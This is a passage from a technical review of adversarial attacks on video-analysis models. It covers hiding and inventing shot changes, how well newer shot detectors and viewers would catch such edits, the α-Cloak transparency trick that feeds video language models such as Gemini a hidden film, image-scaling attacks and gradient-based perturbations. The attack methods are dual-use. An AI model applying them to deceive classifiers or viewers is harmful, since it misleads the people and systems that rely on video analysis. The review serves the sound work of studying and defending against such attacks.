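Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Suppose σ is 20 and the cut brightens the picture by 120 levels. The original cut gives a difference of about 299,000, and steps of 40 levels still give 205,000. The difference first drops below 30,000 when the average covers 25 frames, which makes each step 4.8 levels and the difference about 28,700. Hiding this cut would therefore take a dissolve of about one second at 25 fps. A cut between two shots with similar histograms would need a shorter dissolve.

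Hosseini and colleagues hid every shot change in the three sample films, and the API returned a single shot for each. They mention experiments on other videos but give no results for them. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, by the same calculation that gave 78% for the twelve label tests. The evidence is somewhat stronger than the number of films suggests, because each film had several shot changes.

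When the API treats a whole film as one shot, it produces only one set of shot labels. Someone searching an archive might still find the film, but not the moment they were looking for.

### Inventing a cut

Inserting an unrelated picture creates a false shot change, but a much smaller edit can be enough. The team made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same photograph of a building, and the API correctly returned one shot. They then added 10 to every pixel value in one of the 1,500 frames, and the API reported a shot change there. The brightened frame has a PSNR of 28.1 decibels, well above the 20-decibel guideline. The change of 10 levels is slightly more than the limit of 8 that Plinskiy and colleagues set for their white-box attacks.

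This edit crosses the histogram detector's threshold of 30,000 on some frames but not others. If half of a frame's pixels are at level 60 and half at 180, adding 10 to every pixel empties both counts and fills two new ones, which gives the maximum difference of 300,000. If the pixels are instead spread evenly over all 256 levels, each level has about 586. Adding 10 then empties the ten lowest levels and adds the same number of pixels to level 255, the highest possible. The other counts stay the same, so the difference is 2 × 10 × 586, or about 11,700. This frame would have to become 26 levels brighter to trigger the detector.

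Most photographs lie between these extremes. By the bell-curve formula, adding 10 crosses the threshold if the standard deviation is below about 40 levels. With a standard deviation of 20, the difference is about 59,000. Real histograms also have spikes, because a wall or a clear sky can fill part of the picture with nearly one tone, and these spikes make the difference larger. The team didn't report the histogram difference for their photograph of a building.

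A frozen picture is also the easiest setting for this attack. Nothing else in the video moves, so every other histogram difference is close to zero and any disturbance stands out. If Google's detector compares each jump with the usual amount of change nearby, as many detectors do, it might miss the same edit in an ordinary film, where movement makes the surrounding differences larger. Hosseini and colleagues describe the effect in general terms, but this synthetic video is the only example they document.

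A single altered frame produces two jumps, one when it appears and one when the old picture returns. In the label experiments, 60 inserted pictures produced 60 shots rather than about 120, so Google's detector must have merged or ignored one jump from each pair. The team's own detector has a 10-frame minimum for a similar purpose, to rule out one-frame shots. This would also prevent an attacker from creating shots shorter than 10 frames.

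The team concluded that an attacker could combine removal and generation to get any desired pattern of shot changes. Their reported results are less general. They removed all the changes from three films and added one change to a still picture. They don't describe a test in which they chose an arbitrary pattern for a real film and the API returned exactly that pattern.

### Reading ten random frames a second

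As with labels, Hosseini and colleagues proposed random sampling as a defence, with the detector comparing randomly chosen frames instead of consecutive ones. It would need about 10 frames per second to avoid missing short shots, far more than labelling needs. Sampled frames are further apart and differ more even within a shot, so the threshold would have to be higher. The team also suggested running the detector several times and averaging the results, but they did not test any of these proposals.

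The sampling formula from the label attack gives a rough estimate of the protection. If the detector reads 10 frames out of every 25, it has a 40% chance of reading a given brightened frame. Suppose that reading this frame is enough to create a false boundary, and that averaging means keeping the boundaries found in most runs. With five runs, the false boundary is kept about 32% of the time. But an attacker who knows about the defence can brighten three frames instead of one. The detector then reads at least one of them in 80% of runs, and the false boundary is kept about 94% of the time with five runs. The drawback for the attacker is that the flash lasts an eighth of a second.

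Sampling should help more against hidden cuts. In the one-second dissolve above, consecutive frames differ by 4.8 levels, but sampled frames, which are two and a half places apart on average, differ by 12. The histogram difference rises from about 28,700 to 71,000. The old threshold of 30,000 would catch the dissolve, but one raised to 75,000 to allow for ordinary movement would miss it. How well the defence works therefore depends on how far the threshold has to rise, which only a test on real footage could settle. The attacker could also make the dissolve longer.

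The defence makes the timing of shot changes less exact, because the detector can only place a change between two sampled frames, usually about a tenth of a second apart. Hosseini and colleagues considered this good enough for most applications. That seems reasonable for searching an archive, but the imprecision would be a bigger problem for an editor who needs to cut on the exact frame.

The risk of missing short shots is small at this rate. If a shot falls within one second of video, the chance that the detector reads none of its frames is 35% for two frames, 6% for five frames and less than 0.1% for ten. The original detector already discards shots of fewer than ten frames, so it would miss almost none of the shots it now keeps. At one random frame per second, it would miss a ten-frame shot 60% of the time.

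### Detectors trained on transitions

The smoothing attack turns a cut into a gradual transition, which a detector that looks for single large jumps tends to miss. Later detectors learn to recognise gradual transitions from examples, so whether they catch the altered cut depends heavily on their training data.

*TransNet V2* (Souček and Lokoč, 2020) presents a neural network that processes 100 frames at a time, each reduced to 48 by 27 pixels. It also compares every frame with the 50 before and the 50 after it, using colour histograms and learned features. A dissolve changes the picture little from one frame to the next but a lot over 20 or 30 frames, so comparing frames that are further apart makes it easier to find.

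The network's training examples were 15% real transitions, 35% synthetic cuts and 50% synthetic dissolves lasting 2 to 30 frames. The researchers measured the effect of mixing real and synthetic transitions with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported boundaries that are real) with recall (the share of real boundaries found) and equals 100% only if both are perfect. On validation videos from ClipShots, a collection of online videos, training on real transitions alone gave an F1 of 66.4%. Replacing half of them with synthetic cuts raised it only to 68.2%, while replacing half with synthetic dissolves raised it to 75.3%.

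In *AutoShot*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues kept the general design of TransNet V2 but used a search program to choose the details from about 84 million possible networks. They also collected 853 short videos from a social media platform, with shots averaging 2.6 seconds and transitions that often combine several effects. On test videos from this collection, AutoShot reached an F1 of 0.841, compared with 0.799 for TransNet V2. Gradual transitions remained its main weakness, accounting for 30% of the shots but 54% of those it missed. It was about 2.7 times as likely to miss a gradual transition as a cut.

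Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniShotCut*, trained a detector entirely on synthetic transitions. They argue that people can't reliably mark the frame where a faint dissolve begins, whereas the exact frame is known when a program creates the dissolve. Their 300,000 training videos contain nine main types of transition and 30 subtypes, including wipes, slides and zooms. The detector uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the last frame of each shot directly instead of scoring every frame. It treats a dissolve as a segment with its own start, end and type.

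In *TransVLM*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) also detect whole transitions. They retrained a video language model and gave it optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves between frames, alongside the ordinary images. They tested it and several older detectors on public footage, where most transitions are cuts, and on synthetic videos, where half the transitions last more than a second.

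| Detector | F1 on public footage (Chen and colleagues) | F1 on synthetic transitions (Chen and colleagues) | F1 on recent online videos (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySceneDetect, histogram mode | 0.559 | 0.455 | – |
| PySceneDetect, adaptive mode | 0.684 | 0.290 | – |
| TransNet V2 | 0.752 | 0.194 | 0.814 |
| AutoShot | 0.751 | 0.299 | 0.814 |
| TransVLM | 0.783 | 0.895 | – |
| OmniShotCut | – | – | 0.883 |

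PySceneDetect is an open-source program that uses hand-designed measures of change. The last column comes from a separate test with different scoring rules, so its figures can't be compared with those in the other two columns. Wang and colleagues also measured how well each detector located gradual transitions, by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true segments by their combined length. OmniShotCut scored 0.632, and the older detectors scored at most 0.252.

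Long dissolves cannot fully explain TransNet V2's drop from 0.752 to 0.194. About a third of the transitions in the synthetic set are cuts, and TransNet V2 found only 15% of all transitions, so it must have missed many cuts too. The set deliberately includes subtle cuts between similar pictures. TransVLM also had an advantage, because Chen and colleagues trained it on synthetic videos made with the same program as the test videos. Without those videos in its training, its score on the synthetic test set fell from 0.895 to 0.720.

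Older methods are still in use. *FactorJEPA* (2026) describes a collection of street videos divided into shots with PySceneDetect's adaptive mode, which compares each change in colour and brightness with a running average. This reduces false boundaries from a shaking camera, but a dissolve raises the average along with the individual changes, so it rarely stands out. *From Legacy to Contemporary* (2026), a method for recolouring old films, uses TransNet V2. *MSBench* (2026), a test of video generators, uses OmniShotCut for cuts, TransVLM for gradual transitions, and a third model for unresolved cases. Such a combination would probably be harder to fool than a single detector.

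### Would the 2017 edits still work?

The 2017 version of the attack, which smooths a cut into a one-second dissolve, should work less well against TransNet V2, because dissolves made up half of its training and one second is well within the range of lengths it was trained on. Judging by the synthetic test, a dissolve of several seconds is more likely to get past it. OmniShotCut and TransVLM should do better on long dissolves because they were trained on many.

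The effect of brightening a single frame is harder to predict. Reducing a frame to 48 by 27 pixels removes fine noise but preserves a change that affects every pixel equally, so the brightening would still reach the network. Souček and Lokoč varied the brightness of their training videos, but they changed all the frames of a shot by the same amount to avoid creating false boundaries. This step therefore gave the network no examples of a single brightened frame that it should ignore, though it may have learned from flashes in ordinary footage.

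The closest available evidence on one-frame edits comes from flashes. Lin and colleagues added flashes, captions and archive damage to real shots, producing 2,727 test clips, and compared TransNet V2 with their own detector, PERSIST. PERSIST is trained to distinguish lasting changes in the picture from those that revert within a few frames, as happens after a one-frame edit. When both detectors found about 72% of the real transitions, TransNet V2 reported 1,459 false boundaries and PERSIST 723. The improvement was smaller for flashes, from 476 to 329, even though PERSIST is designed to handle such short disturbances.

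Lin and colleagues found that PERSIST's test for lasting change works less well on jump cuts, where the editor removes a moment from a continuous scene and most of the picture stays the same. They also tried training an ordinary detector on the artificial disturbances. This removed more false boundaries than PERSIST did from the artificial clips (284 compared with 164), but fewer from natural footage (218 compared with 518). Training a detector to ignore one known edit may therefore give little protection against others.

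*From Legacy to Contemporary* uses a simpler check. After TransNet V2 proposes its boundaries, a second network compares the frames on either side of each one and merges the two shots if the frames look alike. This would probably remove a boundary created by adding 10 to the pixel values, because the picture still shows the same building. It would be less effective against an inserted photograph of a car, which does not resemble the frame beside it.

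Planted jumps can also disrupt software that finds copies of known videos. In *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection*, Fojcik and Syga (2025) tested a version that saved computation by analysing only the frames where the difference from the previous frame peaked. When they blacked out the middle frame of every second, its accuracy score fell from 0.93 to 0.37 out of 1. Each black frame creates large jumps, so the software presumably selected black frames and the ones next to them. A version that chose frames midway between the peaks scored 0.88 under the same attack.

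This was an untargeted attack on copy detection, but the software that failed used the same signal as a simple shot detector. The damage depended on how much the software smoothed the difference curve before looking for peaks. With a smoothing window of 100 frames instead of 30, the score under attack was 0.81, although accuracy on unaltered videos dropped to 0.83 because the software skipped short scenes.

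There appears to be no published targeted attack on TransNet V2, AutoShot, OmniShotCut or TransVLM, so their resistance to one is untested. Their F1 scores come from videos with ordinary editing and accidental disturbances. To test them properly, researchers would choose a pattern of shot changes for each film, edit the film to make the detector report that pattern, and count how often it returned exactly that pattern. TransNet V2 would be a convenient first target because its code and trained weights are public, giving researchers full access to its gradients.

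## Do people and models see the same video?

An attacker usually wants viewers of an edited video to still understand the original content and not notice the edit. Hosseini and colleagues required only that viewers understand the content, though they preferred inserted pictures that nobody would notice.

An edit can fool a classifier even when viewers can easily see it. *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (2019) describes an attack that adds a frame with the words "thanks for watching" to a weightlifting video. Viewers can read the caption, but few would find it suspicious. With the caption alone, the classifier still labels the video "BenchPress". Adding a computed perturbation to the caption frame changes the label to "Surfing".

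*Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (2024) tested an attack that places a small logo in a corner of the video. Viewers rated how natural the videos looked and, separately, compared edited videos with the originals to rate how much the edit affected their understanding. The logo affected understanding in fewer than 20% of the edited videos from two test collections and fewer than 30% from a third.

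### The 50-millisecond argument

Hosseini and colleagues argued that people need about 50 milliseconds (ms) to understand a picture, so viewers should not be able to take in one inserted for a single frame, which lasts only 40 ms at 25 fps. This argument is about recognition, and a viewer may well notice a flash without being able to say what the picture was.

They cited *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) for the 50 ms figure. The researchers showed volunteers a digit for 16 ms and then a ring of letters around the same spot. The letters served as a mask, an image that interferes with the perception of an earlier one. The researchers varied only the delay between the start of the digit and the start of the mask, from 16 to 100 ms. Volunteers mostly missed the digit when the delay was 33 ms and mostly saw it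 at 66 ms, and the threshold between the two averaged 43.9 ms.

When an attacker inserts a picture into a film, the next frame of the film acts as the mask. At 25 fps it arrives after 40 ms, which is below the average threshold but not by much. Thresholds also varied between volunteers, with a standard deviation of 10.5 ms. If they follow a bell curve, a fair number of people have a threshold shorter than one frame:

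| Frame rate | Delay before the next frame | Estimated share of people with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 24 fps | 41.7 ms | 42% |
| 25 fps | 40 ms | 36% |
| 30 fps | 33.3 ms | 16% |
| 60 fps | 16.7 ms | under 1% |

These shares were measured with digits and letters in a laboratory, so they are only a rough guide to photographs in a film. They still show that Hosseini and colleagues' rule that viewers can't understand single frames at any rate above 20 fps is too simple. A 60 Hz display would also keep some inserted pictures up for 50 ms, because it refreshes every 16.7 ms and shows each frame of a 25 fps video for two or three refreshes.

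In the same passage, the 2017 paper cites *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture* (Potter, Wyble and colleagues, 2013), whose results point the other way. Potter and colleagues showed volunteers six photographs in quick succession, for as little as 13 ms each, and asked whether a named subject such as "swan" or "traffic jam" had been among them. Volunteers did better than chance at every duration, even when they learned the name only after the last picture. They then had to choose between two pictures that both fitted the name. They chose correctly 73% of the time when they had reported seeing the target, and 52% of the time, about chance, when they had missed it.

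Potter and colleagues also trace the 50 ms figure to theories that people become aware of a picture only after signals have travelled from higher visual areas of the brain back to lower ones. Researchers have estimated that this round trip takes at least 50 ms. Recognition at 13 ms would mean that people don't need the round trip to recognize a picture.

Other researchers later suspected that photographs make poor masks, because a plain area such as a sky does little to disrupt the picture before it. They repeated the experiment with several kinds of mask. With photographs, volunteers again beat chance at 13 ms. With dense coloured lines, the researchers found no sign of recognition at 13 or 27 ms, but volunteers did recognise pictures at 53 ms. Neither experiment included 40 ms.

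The photographic masks are the better guide, since the frame after an inserted picture is normally an ordinary picture too. If the film goes dark right after the inserted picture, there is hardly any mask, and Kousa and Wyble (2026) note in *Conceptual Relatedness Fails as a Search Template Under High-Speed Presentation* that people can clearly perceive a picture flashed for a few milliseconds when nothing follows it. Masks also work better when they share features with the target, according to *The Emergence of Visual Awareness*, so a car may be harder to spot in a film of traffic than in one about animals.

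However, the volunteers in these experiments were trying to find something, unlike a person watching a film about Jane Goodall, who is not looking for a laptop. People can also do better than chance and still miss a picture most of the time. The evidence suggests that some viewers would recognise some 40 ms pictures, so the attack would be easier to notice than the 2017 argument claimed, but detection would be far from certain.

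Asking viewers afterwards what they saw would underestimate how much they recognised. *Briefly Flashed Scenes Can Be Stored in Long-Term Memory* cites an earlier finding that people remembered 80% of masked pictures shown for 120 ms but only 50% of those shown for 50 ms. In *Intrinsic Memorability of Pictures in Rapid Serial Visual Presentation*, people also recognised memorable pictures better than forgettable ones at every duration from 13 to 360 ms.

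### Sixty chances a minute

The label attack inserts the same picture every second, so a viewer has 60 chances to notice it in a one-minute film. People are good at spotting repeats. In *Regularity is not a key factor for encoding repetition* (Thunell and Thorpe, 2019), volunteers watched streams of more than 1,300 photographs at 15 per second. Some photographs appeared six times, separated by one to five others. Volunteers noticed the repeats well above chance, without knowing in advance which photographs would repeat. An earlier experiment, *Memory for Repeated Images in Rapid-Serial-Visual-Presentation Streams of Thousands of Images* (2019), found that people detected repeats above chance even at 120 pictures per second.

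The repeats in these streams were at most 0.4 seconds apart, while an inserted picture returns only after a full second. Volunteers did worse as the gap between repeats grew. Bowman and Avilés (2022), in *No Subliminal Memory for Spaced Repeated Images in Rapid-Serial-Visual-Presentation Streams*, reanalysed data from the earlier experiment to find out whether unnoticed showings make a picture easier to notice later. When two other pictures separated the repeats, the chance of noticing a picture for the first time did not rise with the number of earlier showings. Their statistical test gave moderate support for this, but the result for closer repeats was inconclusive. They suggest that the trace of an unnoticed picture fades if the picture doesn't return within about 220 ms.

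If that is right, each appearance of the inserted picture gives the viewer a new, independent chance to notice it, and even a small chance adds up over a film. A viewer with a 1% chance of noticing each picture would notice at least one within a minute about 45% of the time, and a viewer with a 5% chance would do so 95% of the time. After the first sighting, the viewer also knows what to look for. Nobody seems to have measured the real chance per picture, so these figures only show how quickly repetition makes the attack more likely to be noticed.

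### Tests with viewers

Hosseini and colleagues called several of their edits "hardly noticeable" but reported no test with viewers. Researchers have tested related edits, but no later study seems to have tested whether viewers notice whole pictures inserted once a second.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests in *Just One Moment* (2020). They altered a single frame of each video by at most 16 levels out of 255. Fifteen people watched the original and the altered clip one after the other, for three seconds each, and said whether they noticed a difference. When the altered frame appeared as a still image for two seconds, the viewers easily spotted the stronger perturbations. In the moving video, they reported a difference less often than for two identical copies of the original. The result is more convincing because the viewers knew to look for differences.

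This supports the idea that a brief change can escape notice, but only for a faint change that occurs once. A photograph of a car inserted into a wildlife film can differ from the surrounding frames by 75 levels or more, and it appears repeatedly.

The same fifteen people also watched videos altered by a flickering attack, which shifts the overall colour of every frame by a varying amount. They detected the flicker easily, although Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) had written in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* that it "in some cases may be unnoticeable". Hwang and colleagues cite earlier findings that people detect changes over time more readily than flaws within a picture.

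*LocalStyleFool* (2024) reports a survey of 100 people on several attacks, including one that puts large patches into a few frames. Viewers found the patched videos unnatural, rated them low for consistency from frame to frame, and felt that someone had tampered with them. A patch covers only part of the picture, so a full inserted photograph should be at least as noticeable if it stays on screen as long.

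Results also depend on what viewers are asked. *StyleFool* (2022) showed 80 people an edited video beside its original and asked which was real. The possible answers included "both real", "both unreal" and "unable to judge". This test is harder for the attacker than ordinary viewing, because someone who finds an edited video online has no original to compare it with.

Such a viewer may also notice an edit and take it for an ordinary fault. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) repeats the argument that a single frame is too brief to stand out, but describes its altered frames as "a little bit shaky". Its better argument is that real footage often contains a few unsteady frames. That would not explain a photograph of a laptop in the middle of a wildlife film.

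### What PSNR misses

Tests with viewers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a formula to measure the size of an edit. Hosseini and colleagues used PSNR, which rises by 10 decibels each time the average squared change in pixel value becomes ten times smaller.

The frame they brightened by 10 levels scored 28.1 decibels, while a frame with 5% impulse noise scores at most 19, just below their guideline of 20. A mid-grey frame gets that highest score. In a black or white frame, half of the corrupted values stay the same and the other half move the full 255 levels, which lowers the score to 16.

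These scores are for single frames. PSNR for a whole video averages the squared change over all the frames, so unaltered frames lower the average and raise the score. If the attacker changes one frame in 25, the video's score is 14 decibels higher than the changed frame's.

| Edit at 25 fps | PSNR of an altered frame | PSNR of the whole video | Likely effect on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame per second replaced, differing by 75 levels | 10.6 dB | 24.6 dB | A flash every second |
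| 5% impulse noise in one frame per second | 16–19 dB | 30–33 dB | A burst of specks every second |
| Every frame 10 levels brighter | 28.1 dB | 28.1 dB | A slightly brighter film |
| Every other frame 10 levels brighter | 28.1 dB | 31.1 dB | Constant flicker |

The last two rows show the problem most clearly. A film that is 10 levels brighter throughout looks almost normal. If the attacker brightens only every other frame, the picture flickers 12.5 times a second, which most people would find hard to watch, yet the PSNR improves by 3 decibels because half the frames are unchanged and PSNR ignores their order. If the 20-decibel guideline applied to the whole video, an attacker could show an unrelated photograph once a second and still meet it.

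Hosseini and colleagues warned that even light noise in every frame is very disturbing to watch. Compression makes the effect worse. Codecs rely on neighbouring frames being alike, so when random noise makes them differ, the codec has to lower the quality of each frame to keep the file small.

Two other common measures can also give a high score to a video with a replaced frame. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure in matching frames, and VMAF, developed by Netflix, combines several measures in a model trained on viewers' ratings. Software usually reports either one as an average over the frames. If 24 frames have a perfect SSIM of 1 and the replaced frame scores 0, the average is still 0.96.

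*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025) compared many such measures with laboratory data on human vision. Only FovVideoVDP and ColorVideoVDP predicted how sensitive people are to flicker. This is partly because most video measures use no more than a couple of frames at a time, too few to tell a fast flicker from a slow one. PSNR and SSIM also responded little to contrast masking, in which a busy texture hides a faint pattern. They therefore give visible noise in a clear sky about the same score as identical noise hidden by dense leaves.

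*A Perceptual Model for Eccentricity-dependent Spatio-temporal Flicker Fusion* (2021) models how the visibility of flicker changes with its speed, level of detail and distance from the centre of gaze. A quality measure built on the model correlated closely with viewers' ratings (0.977 to 0.994), but each correlation was calculated from only four or five data points. None of these measures was designed to detect a single unrelated frame, so a test with viewers remains the only good evidence that people miss one.

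### A second film in the same file

An attacker doesn't have to rely on the limits of eyesight if the video player and the model decode the same file differently. Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, present an attack of this kind called α-Cloak, which adapts an earlier method for still images. It uses transparency. Some video formats store a fourth value for each pixel, called alpha (α), alongside red, green and blue. Alpha is 1 for an opaque pixel and 0 for a fully transparent one. A player that supports transparency blends the stored colour with its own background:

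P = αC + (1 − α)B

P is the value on the screen, C is the stored value and B is the background value, all on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Most models accept only red, green and blue, so the preprocessing software discards alpha and passes on C.

Suppose the attacker wants viewers to see a dark grey of 0.2 and the model to receive a light grey of 0.8. The attacker stores 0.8 with an alpha of 0.25. On a black background the second term disappears, and the viewer sees 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Other backgrounds give different results:

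| How the software treats the pixel | Resulting value |
|---|---|
| Blends it with black | 0.2 |
| Blends it with mid-grey (0.5) | 0.575 |
| Blends it with white | 0.95 |
| Discards alpha, as most models' software does | 0.8 |

An attacker who chooses the alpha (transparency) value of every pixel in every frame can store one video for the model and show viewers another. The attack needs no queries and no knowledge of the model. As with the inserted photographs of 2017, the model may describe its input correctly, and the error is in assuming that viewers see the same video.

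Yi and colleagues report a 100% success rate in all their experiments, but the figure means less than it appears to. They first tested five object detectors, which draw boxes around things such as cars and pedestrians: RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and three versions of YOLO. Using footage recorded from a moving car, they hid ten videos behind ten others. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's boxes matched the hidden video better than any of the 20 other videos in the collection, and every attack met this test. On average, the boxes overlapped with the labelled objects in the hidden video by 44%, and with those in the visible one by 8%.

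Open-VCLIP, which matches videos to written labels, ranked the hidden video's label first for 71.56% of 6,660 combined videos from UCF101 and in the top five for 90.68%. The success rate is therefore about 72% by the usual standard for a targeted attack. Some of the failures may be the model's ordinary mistakes. The visible video's label came first only 0.06% of the time, so the model's top label almost never matched the video that people would see.

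The test on a large commercial model used three examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, described the hidden video in all three. These results can show that the mismatch existed in that system, but they give little evidence of how often the attack would work.

### What gives α-Cloak away

The attack visibly degrades the video. Alpha can't exceed 1, so on a black background no pixel can look brighter than its stored value. Yi and colleagues therefore compress the visible film's pixel values into the range from 0 to 0.4 and the hidden film's into the range from 0.4 to 1. White areas of the visible film turn medium-dark grey. The visible film also loses its colour, because a single alpha value dims red, green and blue by the same proportion.

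Viewers could easily follow a dark black-and-white film, but they would almost certainly notice that it is dark and colourless. If brightness in the original is spread evenly from black to white, the dimming alone gives a PSNR of 9.2 decibels, which is worse than replacing a frame with an unrelated photograph. Yi and colleagues say the attack leaves no perceptible artefacts, but they report no test with viewers. The claim is more plausible for footage that was already dark and grey, such as a night recording from a security camera.

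The player's background is a bigger obstacle. Most of the desktop players that Yi and colleagues checked, including VLC and QuickTime, use black. Several web players, including YouTube's, use grey, and the iPhone's Photos app uses white for full-size playback. On mid-grey, the visible film fades badly and the hidden one begins to show through. By the formula, a pixel meant to appear at 0.2 would range from 0.45 to 0.6, depending on the hidden film. Where the hidden film is darkest, the visible one turns into a faint negative. Preview images can also reveal the edit, since some players use a different background for them.

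The attack also needs a file format that stores transparency. WebM, HEVC and Apple ProRes 4444 can, but Yi and colleagues list MP4, AVI and WMV as formats that can't. If a platform converts an upload to one of these, it discards the alpha values and every viewer sees the hidden film. Live cameras also normally record video without transparency. Yi and colleagues warn that a self-driving car could mistake a busy road for an empty one, but the attacker would first need a way to feed the car a prepared file in place of its camera's video.

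Two suggested defences are checking the alpha values for unnatural patterns and blending every frame with black before analysis. Blending recovers the film that people see in a player with a black background. It doesn't help if their player uses grey or white, because the model and the viewer would still receive different pictures. A platform could avoid the problem by converting each upload to an opaque format once and giving that version to both the model and the viewers.

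### Pixels that the model never receives

Image-scaling attacks, which Yi and colleagues cite as related work, exploit the software that shrinks a picture before analysis. The simplest shrinking method keeps only one pixel from each small area. To reduce a 1920-by-1080 frame to 224 by 224, it keeps 50,176 of about 2.07 million pixels, or 2.4%. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the model's entire input, while viewers see the original picture with scattered odd dots. A system that reads only the first frame of every second has the same weakness, since it uses 4% of the frames at 25 fps.

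The remedy is also similar, which is to have the software average all the pixels in each area. An altered pixel then has only about one forty-first of the influence it would otherwise have. The attack is probably harder on video than on a still image, because lossy video compression tends to blur isolated dots before the resizing step.

Shrinking frames can also remove things that people see clearly. Cao and colleagues placed a harmful clip in a small window in the corner of every frame. The clip was obvious to viewers, but video language models compress each frame to save computation, and the clip often had no effect on the models' answers.

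## How are perturbations computed when the model is known?

The 2017 attack that inserted photographs worked because some of the frames given to the classifier really did show a car. Another kind of attack keeps the content of every frame and adds a faint pattern that shifts the classifier's scores towards a different label. A white-box attacker, who knows the model, can calculate this pattern. Finding it by trial and error would be impractical because a clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels contains about 2.4 million values.

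### Loss, step and projection

The attacker first needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the goal. For a targeted attack with the label y*, a common choice is:

L = −ln p(y*)

Here p(y*) is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's label. If "surfing" has a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, and at 90% it is 0.1. An untargeted attacker lowers the probability of the correct label instead. If a classifier gives "archery" 70%, "bowling" 29% and "surfing" 1%, an untargeted attack only has to make "bowling" more probable than "archery", whereas an attack that targets "surfing" has to raise it from 1% to above both.

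Next the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, using backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks. Training adjusts the model's parameters, but the attacker keeps those fixed and changes the video. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all 2.4 million derivatives. An attacker without access to the model's internals has to estimate them from queries.

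The attacker then moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

X*ₖ₊₁ = Π( X*ₖ − α · sign(∇L(X*ₖ)) )

X*ₖ is the video after k steps, ∇L is the gradient and α is the step size. Taking only the sign of the gradient moves each value by exactly α, up or down. Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest value inside it. With a budget of 8 levels per pixel, a value that started at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so if a step takes it to 109, the projection returns it to 108. A value that started at 3 can range only from 0 to 11, because pixel values can't be negative.

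This procedure is called projected gradient descent. A faster version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes the video by the full allowed amount in a single step. It usually does worse because the gradient changes as the video changes. Neither method is certain to find a perturbation that works, so a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

### What averaging over frames costs

A linear example shows how the number of altered frames matters. Take a video of 16 frames with only three pixels each, a, b and c. For each frame, the classifier computes a margin, the score of the attacker's label minus the score of the current one:

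m = 0.02a − 0.01b + 0.03c + constant

It then averages the 16 margins and gets −0.4, so the video keeps its current label. With a budget of 8 levels, the best edit to a frame raises a and c by 8 and lowers b by 8, which adds 8 × (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03) = 0.48 to its margin. If the attacker edits all 16 frames, the average rises to 0.08 and the label changes. If the attacker edits only four, the average rises by a quarter as much, 0.12, to −0.28, and the label does not change. To change the label by editing four frames, the attacker would need a budget of about 27 levels.

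Real frames have far more pixels, so faint noise can have a large effect. A 224-by-224 colour frame holds 150,528 values. If all their weights were equal in size, each would need to be only 0.0000004 for an 8-level edit to add the same 0.48. Random noise of 8 levels would typically move the margin by only about 0.001, because most of its effects cancel out. The attacker uses the gradient to choose changes that all move the margin in the same direction.

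The cost of leaving frames alone also depends on how the budget measures size:

| What the budget limits | Effect of editing 4 frames, compared with all 16 |
|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value (L∞) | 25% |
| L2 size of the whole perturbation | 50% |
| Sum of the L2 sizes of the frames | 100% |

With either L2 limit, the attacker can use the unused share of the budget on the four edited frames. With the last limit, editing four frames works as well as editing all 16, but only while the scores stay linear. If the classifier averages probabilities instead of raw scores, editing four of the 16 frames can raise the probability of the attacker's label by at most 25 percentage points, however heavy the edits are.

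### Edits that spread to later frames

Wei and colleagues used the summed limit in the last row to attack recurrent networks, which process frames in order and carry a memory from each frame to the next. Editing an early frame changes this memory, which affects the scores of later, unedited frames.

If each frame's margin in the linear example also includes 90% of the effect on the previous frame's margin, an edit to the first of 16 frames has about eight times the total effect of the same edit to the last one. Editing the first four frames then gives the attacker 36% of the effect possible from editing all 16, while editing the last four gives only 10%.

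The perturbations in the experiments were also concentrated in early frames. In the published examples, the perturbation shrank almost to zero over the last 20 of 40 frames, although the network still mislabelled those frames. When Wei and colleagues limited the edit to the first eight frames, the network still mislabelled the later, unaltered frames. The effect didn't always last to the end, as the network labelled one video's final four frames correctly again.

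Editing fewer frames also saves computation. One step took 2.85 seconds for all 40 frames and 0.09 seconds for one.

To test whether memory was responsible, Wei and colleagues replaced the recurrent part of the network with simple averaging. With edits to the first 20 frames, the attack fooled the averaging network on 87.3% of videos, a basic recurrent network on 95.2%, and two types with longer memories (LSTM and GRU) on every video. These attacks were all untargeted. The paper gives a formula for targeted attacks but reports no success rate for them.

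The difference is much larger when the attacker edits a single frame. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* tested a version of Wei and colleagues' attack, again untargeted, on two networks. On UCF101 it fooled an LSTM, which is a recurrent network, 52.8% of the time, but it fooled I3D, which analyses a block of frames together using filters that span space and time, only 10.1% of the time. On HMDB51, another collection of human actions, the rates were 95.2% and 5.7%. High success with one edited frame therefore depends as much on the network being recurrent as on the attack.

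The same paper also tested searching for the most influential frame instead of fixing it in advance. On UCF101, this raised the success rate of the paper's own attack against the LSTM network from 56.2% to 57.2%, a difference within the reported margin of variation. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a later attack, AstFocus, that targets key frames and key regions within them at the same time.

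### One perturbation for many videos

All of this assumes that the attacker has the finished video and time to work on it. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on videos the attacker has not seen. To find one, the attacker minimises the average loss over many training videos:

L(δ) = (1/N) × [loss(X₁ + δ) + … + loss(X_N + δ)]

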